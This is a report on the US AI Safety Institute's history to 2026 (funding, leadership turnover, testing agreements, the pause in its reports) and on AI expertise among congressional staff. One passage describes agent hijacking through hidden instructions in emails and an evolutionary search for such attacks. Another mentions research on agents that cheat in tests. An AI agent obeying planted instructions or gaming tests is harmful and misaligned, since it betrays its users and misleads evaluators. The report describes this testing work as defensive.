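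The institute also started as its parent agency, NIST, was losing research money. Congress cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $890.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $857.2 million in fiscal 2024, according to a NIST budget presentation (2024). Any large transfer to the institute would have taken more from scientists whose funding was already falling.

In a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a coalition welcomed the first $10 million and asked Congress for the full $47.7 million. Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group, was still asking for the full amount in a similar letter in May 2025.

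### The dispute over Christiano

In March 2024, before Commerce had announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it (*NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*). The article relied on at least two anonymous sources, who said employees feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. One source also said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. Raimondo reportedly made the decision.

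The article does not say how many people objected or name anyone who resigned. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied when VentureBeat published it. The article is good evidence that someone inside NIST was unhappy, but weak evidence of a general revolt.

Some of the worry was about Christiano's predictions. He had put the chance that AI development ends in "doom" at 50%, according to an Ars Technica report copied on NewsBlur. NIST's reputation rests on careful measurement, and critics regarded such forecasts as speculation. The House Science Committee had also already criticised NIST, in the December 2023 letter that raised concerns about RAND, for not announcing a competitive process for research grants connected with the institute.

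Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment. He told VentureBeat that the executive order specifically asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also argued that the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring. But he understood why NIST scientists were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks, and said Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would drive her best scientists away.

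Christiano's forecasts matter more for choosing tests than for running them. Other scientists can check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, whatever the tester believes about catastrophe. But a head of safety who expects catastrophe might neglect more ordinary harms such as bias. The order had already set some priorities, which limited his freedom to follow his own. The complaint about the hiring process is harder to answer, because a new testing body needs other scientists' trust, which a secretive appointment would undermine.

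### What the institute finished

By October 2024 the institute had signed agreements with two leading AI developers and begun testing their new models before release, according to the White House. The White House did not name the companies in that announcement, but the institute's joint tests with UK AISI that autumn covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute had agreed access and tested major models within a year of opening, which was fast for an office with so little money.

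A larger group of companies, including Google, Apple, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to help the institute write guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not join (Fortune, 2025). Helping to write guidelines is a much smaller commitment than handing over an unreleased model.

The institute and NIST also published guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that people could also use dangerously. NIST's existing staff deserve some of the credit, as they had released a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, before the institute existed. In October 2024 the institute asked the public for advice on using AI models responsibly in chemistry and biology, a first step towards guidance on such models.

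The institute's tests were voluntary, but the US government, unlike Britain's, also required developers of the most powerful models to report their own safety test results to the Commerce Department. It did so under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly. Government specialists could use them to decide what to test, although a company's own results are no substitute for independent ones.

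President Biden expanded the institute's role that October with a national security memorandum that put it at the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. The institute was also due to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November.

All of this work depended on presidential directives, which the next president could withdraw, and on funding that Congress had to renew. The staff's jobs were also insecure. Fortune reported that most were still on probation in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office.

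## The US institute after the change of administration, 2025–2026

The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but changed its mission and renamed it twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In spring 2026 it had about 30 staff and a budget of $10 million a year, and had carried out 40 evaluations of AI models. It went through several leaders in quick succession that year, and by November it had no permanent director and no open jobs, and had reportedly stopped publishing its research.

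### Staff cuts at NIST

Many of the institute's staff were probationary and therefore the easiest to dismiss, so reports of layoffs at NIST in February 2025 alarmed AI policy groups. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued in Fortune that the savings would be "trivial" and that the country would lose its ability to spot AI that could create nuclear or biological risks. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, described the institute's reduced capacity as less surprising than the cuts elsewhere at NIST. President Biden had created the institute to support an approach to AI that put managing risks ahead of unrestricted innovation.

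NIST had about 420 fewer employees by May 2025. Some had accepted offers to resign, retire early or leave in return for a payment, and others were probationary staff whose jobs the agency had cut. NIST gave a single figure for both groups, so the number of people who left against their will is unclear.

NIST continued to lose staff, and by early 2026 it had lost more than 700 positions since the change of administration, according to Kevin Stine, the director of its Information Technology Laboratory, in a CyberScoop report. His laboratory had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. The laboratory is separate from the institute but does much of NIST's work on AI measurement and standards, so the institute had fewer colleagues to call on.

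The US institute survived. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, put the US institute's staff at about 30, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). That total would include anyone hired since January 2025, so it doesn't show how many of the original staff remained. At least one senior job had changed hands. Andrew Kane was chief of staff by March 2026, according to a NIST presentation (2026). Mara Quintero Campbell had held that post in the institute's first leadership team.

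### A different mission

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the renamed body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Lutnick as saying that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Lutnick was exaggerating the power of the old institute, whose guidance and tests were voluntary.

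NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute's current remit. Staff make voluntary testing agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. They are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also compare American and foreign AI, look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' models, and help industry write voluntary standards. They are also supposed to guard American companies against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

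Much of this continues the work of the Biden years, but competition with China and the defence of American companies are now far more prominent. The word "demonstrable" seems to leave less room for research on whether people could lose control of future AI systems, a question UK AISI still studies.

Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By the end of that month, the institute had adopted the phrase in its second renaming, which changed less than the first and left its tasks the same.

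### The seventeen tasks

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 recommended more than 90 policy actions. It named NIST in over 25 of them and gave the institute 17 tasks, which NIST sorts into six areas. The table gives an example of the work in each area. Most of its results come from NIST's March 2026 presentation.

| Area | Example of the work | Results by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National security tests | Build and update tests of AI's cyber, chemical and biological abilities | Tests of leading developers' models, some before release |
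| Global competition | Evaluate advanced Chinese models, including for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Reports on models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI |
| Security research | Find and reduce weaknesses in AI systems | An automated system for attacking AI agents |
| Measurement science | Improve the methods for testing AI | Research on AI agents that cheat in tests, and a publication on statistical models |
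| Voluntary standards | Write guidance that agencies can use to run their own tests | Draft guidelines on automated evaluations |
| Coordination between agencies | Bring government experts together to test models and share findings | A taskforce with members from the Homeland Security, Energy and Defense departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health |

These tasks call for several kinds of specialist. In December 2025 the institute invited software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, computational biologists and measurement scientists to register their interest. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations through nonprofits as options. A biologist who can judge whether a model's advice is dangerous can't usually build the software that runs thousands of tests,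 so a small team can't easily fill a gap by reassigning staff.

Thirty staff for seventeen tasks is fewer than two people per task. Several tasks are also ongoing, because each major new model needs another round of tests. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

Six months later, the institute had stopped hiring. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. Each is marked as "not hiring at this time". NIST gives no reason, but a budget that had not grown in three years is a plausible one. The Applied Systems team still took part in a National Academies research associateship that accepts applications in February and August.

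Employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. UK AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. The US citizenship requirement makes it easier to put staff on sensitive work, but it excludes many of the foreign researchers who work for AI companies in California.

### What the staff produced

The institute's agreements with leading developers allow its staff to examine models before and after release. The companies waive the terms of service that forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the institute gives them its results in confidence.

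In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in making such agreements. The institute also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute later removed the details of the three new agreements from its website, Quartz (2026) reported.

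One of the institute's more original projects deals with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent that reads them obeys the attacker instead of the user. Institute staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that searches for attacks automatically, using an evolutionary algorithm that tries many attacks, keeps the most promising and varies them to produce better ones. The amount of searching needed to break into a model shows how hard the model is to exploit.

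The institute concluded that security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt. It also found Chinese models more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. That result suits the administration, but the institute published its improved evaluation code, so outside researchers can check some of the work.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more even-handed than the center's remit might suggest. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model on June 16, 2026, and the 21-page report is dated July 8, 22 days later. It rates GLM-5.2's overall abilities as similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities as similar to those of an Anthropic model only four months older. The cyber result agrees with UK AISI's finding of a gap of four to seven months.

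NIST's public summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), reports that the model refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and would help develop cyberattacks. But it also describes the model as potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models, which officials would probably have left out if they only wanted to disparage a Chinese competitor.

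Companies also cite the institute's tests. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber abilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This suggests that the institute's opinion carried some weight in a major dispute, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in publicising favourable findings.

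### The budget

The institute receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a Granted AI blog post about research funding, describes $55 million as an operating budget for fiscal 2026, but the two figures cover different things.

In their statement explaining the FY26 spending bill, House and Senate negotiators directed "no less than $55,000,000" to AI research and measurement across NIST and "up to $10,000,000" to work through CAISI (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*). In an April letter to appropriators in the U.S. House (2026), a coalition of nonprofits, universities and companies treated the $10 million as part of the $55 million, as does Granted AI's breakdown.

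The institute had also received $10 million in each of the previous two fiscal years. With 30 staff, that is about $333,000 a person for salaries, computing and everything else, less than a third of the $1.1 million per position in NIST's fiscal 2025 request. Either the institute spent very little on testing models, or it relied on people and computers funded from other budgets.

The table compares the two sums with proposals for a larger institute.

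| Annual amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The institute | Approved for fiscal 2026 |
| At least $55 million | AI research and measurement across NIST | Approved for fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | The institute, under a House bill, H.R. 9363 | Passed by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| $50–100 million | The institute | Proposed by the America First Policy Institute |
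| Up to $155 million | A much larger institute, plus $155–275 million in set-up costs | Proposed by the Federation of American Scientists |

Members of both parties on the House Science Committee wanted more funding for the institute than H.R. 9363 offered. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew his amendment because he thought it was too early to know what the institute would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Even if the bill becomes law, appropriators will decide how much the institute gets each year.

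Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed in July 2026 that the institute needed more resources. He explained that people who can test advanced AI could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted them to join the government for "tours of duty". UK AISI already recruits on similar terms, but with far more money.

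### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the institute. Burns, an AI researcher, had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that the administration had ousted Burns after four days.

Officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

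The Commerce Department gave a different account. On April 23 an official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. By the department's account, Burns was still in the process of joining when it selected Chris Fall. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started work, but in both the department chose him and then replaced him.

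A reasonable objection to Burns, unrelated to the Pentagon, was that he would have overseen tests of his recent employer's models. Ian Hogarth faced a similar conflict in Britain in 2023 and sold his Anthropic shares. But Commerce could have dealt with Burns's conflict before offering him the job. If the Post is right, the department and the White House had not agreed on the appointment beforehand. Other candidates may have taken the episode as a warning, because many people who know how to test advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it.

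Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He had also held senior research posts in the Navy and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. He knew government science well, but unlike Burns he had not made his career in AI.

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director on July 20, 2026, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the department's confirmation. An official then said that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In April, however, the department had announced him as "the next Director" without describing the job as temporary. Khanna wrote that public reporting indicated that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns. The department didn't give a reason for Fall's departure.

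Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become director of NIST on June 30 and now took charge of the institute as well. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant on November 8, almost 16 weeks after Fall resigned. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, which had a $1.85 billion budget in fiscal 2026.

The institute was also losing influence to other agencies. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that the White House's announcement of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it.

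### The pause in publication

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. It also directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of the models' cyber abilities.

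A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

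Some results may be worth keeping secret, since a detailed account of how a model finds software weaknesses could help an attacker. Officials were particularly worried about Anthropic's Mythos. But a blanket pause also withholds results that businesses could use to choose safer products. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its work on DeepSeek had helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported a role for the NSA but wanted it to work with CAISI.

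The pause was partial, at least at first. The institute released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and, later that month, published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the joint tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Both models were Chinese, so officials may have applied the pause mainly to American ones.

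Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. Khanna cited reporting that the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, and he asked Lutnick for an explanation by September 1. The AI Action Plan calls for publishing such findings only "as appropriate", so the administration could stop without changing the plan. In November the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

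### The move towards the White House

Responsibility for AI inside the administration was unsettled throughout this period. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, left the White House in early 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to follow by the end of June. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were involved in the response to powerful new models and had clashed. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, head of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI.

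On October 12 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, carried a Reuters summary of the report. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the institute's leaders closer to where the administration made decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns was replaced. The White House therefore does not appear to have taken control against Lutnick's wishes.

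The institute has a staff of about 30, so the three senior officials probably make up much of its leadership. The Associated Press did not confirm their transfer in November, but two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told it that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the institute is still part of NIST and reports to Raman.

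Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings to please AI companies or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating the safety of AI models as a national security matter that needed secrecy. He thought this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He argued that decisions of such public importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

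None of the critics cites a test result that officials changed, and the GLM-5.2 report suggests that staff could still publish mixed findings in July 2026. The evidence of political interference is stronger for appointments and publication than for testing. The administration reportedly removed Burns because of his former employer, and officials reportedly told the institute to pause its reports. Without those reports, outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether anyone had interfered with the tests.

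Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could make the institute more prominent and help it get more money. Britain's experience gives some support to the claim about prominence, since UK AISI's leaders had direct access to the Prime Minister and he responded publicly to their November warning. But UK AISI also published that warning and many of its test results, so outsiders could compare what its experts found with what the government did.

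By early November, closer ties to the White House had not increased the institute's budget or reopened hiring. Congress controls the budget, and many members already wanted to increase it. Kratsios could help by pressing for a larger request in the president's next budget, but he would also have to persuade Congress that the institute could use the money well without a permanent director.

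## AI specialists in Congress, 2025–2026

Committee staff hold most of the technical knowledge of AI in Congress. In members' own offices, a single aide usually covers AI along with other subjects. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. By then Horizon was placing larger classes of fellows, and other programmes were training existing congressional staff. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers, so from January 2027 they will fill most committee jobs.

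### Committee staff and personal staff

Committee staff write briefings for the members of their committee. Each member's personal staff then interpret the briefing and adapt it to what the member cares about. Members who aren't on a committee that handles AI bills get less of this help.

Irwin's finding covers only people whom House members employ directly, so it leaves out committee staff, the Senate and fellows paid by outside organizations. Irwin also does not describe an office-by-office count. But the finding fits what is known about individual jobs. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists five fellows from the 2025 class who were moving into permanent posts, and none of the five works only on AI.

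Dhruv Kathuria, a legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky, covers emerging technologies as one of five areas, along with labour and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, and telecommunications. Connor Sandagata's job with Senator Cynthia Lummis is the closest to an AI post, but it also includes export controls and permits for data centres. Joshua Chavez, who works for Representative John McGuire, covers defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade.

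The two committee jobs are more specialised. Ilona Bodnar advises the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on AI, quantum computing, cybersecurity and how the government buys technology. Rahul Hebbar handles export controls and global technology standards for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

### Representative Moran's AI fellow

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced in October 2026 that he would hire an AI fellow for his personal staff in the next Congress. His office already has an aide who covers AI along with other subjects, but the fellow would be "only dedicated to AI issues". Moran wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so the fellow may not be a technologist.

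His committee assignments explain why he might want his own AI specialist. He sits on Ways and Means, which writes tax law, and on the Ethics Committee. He also sits on the select committee on competition with China, which has several technology specialists but can't amend bills or send them to the House floor. Yet he has been one of the most active House Republicans on AI safety, and in June he introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. A specialist could help him draft more such bills, although other committees would still decide whether to advance them.

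Irwin reports that other members are likely to make similar hires. But a job in a member's personal office ends when the member leaves Congress. Moran announced the post before the election, so it depended on his winning another term.

### Larger classes of fellows

Horizon expanded fastest. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) says the organisation had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 in 2026, its largest class. The first class had 15. According to the notice, the biggest obstacle to further growth was a shortage of Horizon's own staff. This suggests that Horizon wasn't short of suitable applicants or willing hosts, although a job advert is bound to stress the need for staff.

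The notice does not give the number of these fellows who went to Congress. The Washington Examiner counted 15 placements in Republican and Democratic congressional offices, which would be less than a fifth of the 80. If the 2026 class divided the same way, six or seven of its 35 fellows would work in Congress and the rest in agencies and think tanks. The newspaper may have missed some placements, so the true share could be higher.

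In 2025 Horizon also started a Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme that offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000 a person. Its first two groups had more than 60 participants, and Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants, an average of under $7,000 per participant. Horizon planned to take 100 to 150 or more people a year and to raise total grants above $1 million a year. Participants have to find their own jobs, so they shouldn't be added to the number of fellows placed.

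TechCongress grew much less. It had 14 fellows in 2025 and aimed for 20 in 2026 (TechCongress, 2025). To find them, it widened its search to specialists in digital public services, climate technology, criminal justice and space science. Sixteen fellows arrived in January (TechCongress, 2026), but its later list of placements names 15, a quarter below the target. *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists the sixteenth without an office.

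TechCongress does not explain the shortfall. The table shows where the 15 fellows went, according to TechCongress's announcement. Committee placements appear under the party whose staff the fellow joined.

| Host office | Chamber | Party | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs Committee | House | Republican | Export controls, semiconductors |
| Select committee on China | House | Republican | AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, robotics |
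| Oversight and Government Reform Committee | House | Democratic | Federal technology, including AI, privacy and cybersecurity |
| Judiciary Committee | House | Democratic | AI, intellectual property, antitrust, surveillance |
| Appropriations Committee | House | Not stated | Modernising the committee's own work |
| Julie Fedorchak | House | Republican | AI and energy, including data centres |
| Matt Van Epps | House | Republican | Science, space, cybersecurity, energy, trade, education |
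| Doris Matsui | House | Democratic | Energy, environment, technology |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | House | Democratic | AI regulation, data centres, automation, privacy |
| Lori Trahan | House | Democratic | Consumer protection, especially privacy |
| Mike Rounds | Senate | Republican | AI, data, quantum computing, workforce |
| Eric Schmitt | Senate | Republican | AI and other technologies for national security |
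| Brian Schatz | Senate | Democratic | AI governance, online safety, privacy, Senate modernisation |
| Mark Warner | Senate | Democratic | AI and the future of work, government performance |
| Ron Wyden | Senate | Democratic | Privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection |

Ten fellows joined the House, including all five placed with committees, and five joined the Senate. Eight worked for Democrats and six for Republicans. TechCongress aims for equal numbers, and if the remaining fellow, on Appropriations, worked for the Republican side, the split was eight to seven.

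The announced work of nine of the 15 fellows includes AI, but all nine also cover other subjects, so counting all 15 as AI staff would be wrong. Even an office that works on AI may assign its fellow to something else. Lori Trahan, for example, released a draft bill of nearly 270 pages on advanced AI models with Jay Obernolte in June 2026, but TechCongress describes her fellow's job as consumer protection with a focus on privacy.

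The best estimate is that TechCongress has placed 138 people since the programme began, across every kind of technology policy. It had placed 123 by June 2025, including that year's class, and it placed 15 more in 2026. The total matches the "nearly 140" that Khan reported in June 2026. Roll Call gave 140 that February, when fellows were still interviewing with offices, and had probably rounded up from 138 or 139. The figure of 130 that TechCongress published in late 2025 is harder to explain, because adding the 2026 placements would bring the total to 145, but it may have been rounded.

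### Programmes for Republicans and existing staff

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Congress lacks technical talent "especially on the right". His think tank's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship tries to address this by training people who already work in Republican politics, rather than placing newcomers in host offices.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says it launched the AI Policy Leadership Network, the programme for senior policymakers that Hammond's think tank co-sponsors. The partnership connects Horizon to conservative policymakers while senior Republicans are attacking effective altruism.

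Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy runs the Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship, a bipartisan programme for congressional staff who develop policy, draft bills or oversee federal programmes. The school lists Emily Tavoulareas, a founder of the US Digital Service, as the fellowship's designer and leader. Participants study cases of what happened after a law passed, so that they can write laws that agencies can carry out. According to the school, the spring 2026 course met on Fridays from 4:30 to 7:00 pm between March 20 and May 1, a total of 17.5 hours over seven sessions if it met every week. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI also holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

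Teaching existing staff has practical advantages. They already know how their office works and have the member's trust, whereas a TechCongress fellow needs three weeks of orientation before interviewing for a placement. Congress pays their salaries, which avoids public doubt about who employs a senator's adviser. Training also suits personal offices, where an aide who covers five subjects will still be covering them next year and can learn enough to ask a company better questions and recognise a sales pitch.

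But 17.5 hours of instruction can't turn a legislative aide into an engineer. Courses also don't add staff, so an aide who has learned which questions to ask may not have time to look for the answers. Outside organisations still choose what to teach, sometimes with the companies' help, as on the leadership network's trips to San Francisco.

Newcomers are more useful when an office has to assess a technical claim itself. An aide with basic training might know to ask how a company tested its model, but someone who has built such tests can judge the answer. A committee that writes AI law needs at least one person with that experience. Most personal offices could probably manage with a trained generalist who knows which committee specialist to call.

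### The November 2026 elections

Democrats retook the House after four years in the minority, according to CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026). By November 22, they had at least 258 of its 435 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also took the Senate, where Republicans had held a 53–47 majority, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). A win in Alaska brought them to 56 Senate seats, according to *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (2026) on the politics blog Outside the Beltway.

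The results matter for AI staff because the majority party hires most committee staff. Before the election, Irwin pointed out that if the House changed hands, Democrats would choose most of the few AI experts in Congress. Republican committee staff who have spent two years learning about AI may now lose their jobs, however good they are. Those at risk include Hebbar, who was a fellow with the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority staff before the committee hired him.

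The timing could help some fellows find jobs. TechCongress says its mid-career fellows serve until December 2026, with an optional extra month to write about their experience and look for work. The two fellows on the Democratic staffs of the Judiciary and Oversight committees will finish just as those staffs become the majority and can hire more people. Those on the Republican staffs of Foreign Affairs and the China committee will be leaving staffs that are losing the majority and will have fewer jobs to offer. A Democratic chair might still prefer lawyers or former aides to a technologist with one year's experience.

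Personal offices will change too. The staff of defeated and retiring members lose their jobs, including any who have taken an AI course. New members will have to build an office from nothing and fill many urgent jobs before they consider hiring an AI specialist.

The fellowship programmes cannot react quickly. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, applications for the January 2027 class have closed and the next round opens in summer 2027. If TechCongress keeps to its policy of placing equal numbers of fellows with each party, about half of the new fellows will join Republicans, who will control no committee in either chamber. Those fellows will have less influence over which bills advance, but they may be more useful to their hosts, because a minority with fewer paid staff needs a free specialist more.

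Congress could have a lot of AI work in the same two years. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, doubts that it could easily pass a strong AI law, because the law would need 60 votes in the Senate and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. He expects more from bipartisan measures, deals attached to spending and defence bills, Senate questioning of nominees, and hearings at which company staff testify under oath. Hearings depend heavily on congressional staff. For example, Wiblin wants Congress to ask OpenAI for all its experiments on whether a new model design makes AI harder to monitor. Someone on the committee must know enough to write that question and notice if the answer is incomplete.

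### Should Congress hire its own experts?

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who asked why Congress doesn't just hire its own experts, sees the shortage of AI knowledge as part of an older problem. Voters choose legislators from many backgrounds, so Congress needs professional staff to supply the knowledge its members lack. In a parliamentary system, civil servants supply more of that knowledge.

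Max Moran makes a similar case from the left in The American Prospect. He reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total. They don't all work on AI, but Congress has few independent specialists to check what they say. Moran wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995.

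Transformer sets out several options. Congress could revive the office, expand the technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or put more money into committee staff. It could also create a new office of specialists in designing regulations. Kosar accepts that none of these would attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but he thinks Congress could use them to hire experts who know far more than the average legislator.

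Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a new Office of Technology Assessment would cost close to $100 million a year. That is about 19 times what Horizon spent in 2024, but a tiny share of the federal budget. Graves also thinks the office would need a different design, because committees, which requested the old office's studies, have less power in Congress than they did in the 1990s.

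Germany's experience suggests that a new office need not be as slow as critics found the old one. The German parliament kept a similar office and had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release. That one report shows that a parliamentary office can respond to a new technology within a legislative session, though it doesn't prove that an American one would be fast.

Expanding GAO's team would be the easiest step, since the team already exists. The Brennan Center supports this but considers it insufficient, because Congress also tends to call the same witnesses and needs regular access to a wider range of experts. GAO plans to cut its total staff by about a tenth, which makes even this modest expansion harder.

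*Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) recommends overhauling committee jurisdictions and hiring more committee specialists, which would put expertise closest to the drafting of bills. The two recommendations are related because responsibility for AI is spread across many committees. In 2026, TechCongress fellows worked on AI or the chips it runs on for the Foreign Affairs, Judiciary, Oversight and China committees in the House alone. Unless Congress concentrates the work, each committee will need to hire its own expert or borrow one.

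Money is the main practical obstacle. Slow Boring's *Congress needs to invest in itself* reports that frustrated mid-level staff can earn far more in the private sector, even after pay increases in 2022. Kosar told the newsletter that higher salaries alone would not be enough, because offices also need the budget to hire more people. He said Congress's responsibilities have multiplied over the past 40 to 50 years while the number of committee staff has fallen. Because a member's budget is fixed, raising a technologist's pay to keep them leaves less for other staff.

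Kosar also told Transformer that Congress can make its support agencies as large as it likes, but that members don't seem to want to. Voters often think Congress has too many staff already, and a member who votes for more can expect an opponent to bring it up. Congress would also have to provide the money through annual spending bills, which the president must sign.

Even if Congress found the money, a new majority could replace the committee experts, as Democrats can in January 2027. GAO's analysts serve both parties and normally keep their jobs when control changes, so they can build up knowledge over many years. But their jobs are not guaranteed either. The Office of Technology Assessment also served both parties, and a new majority abolished it within a year of winning an election.

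## What fellows did next, and how much the fellowships caused

Most fellows stay in policy or public service after their placement, according to the programmes that placed them. Horizon puts the share at over 90% and TechCongress at about two-thirds. Neither seems to have published a comparison with similar applicants it turned down, so outsiders can't tell how many fellows would have gone into government anyway. The best comparison available, *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), covers four other American fellowships, none of them about AI. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job than finalists who were not selected.

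### How many stayed

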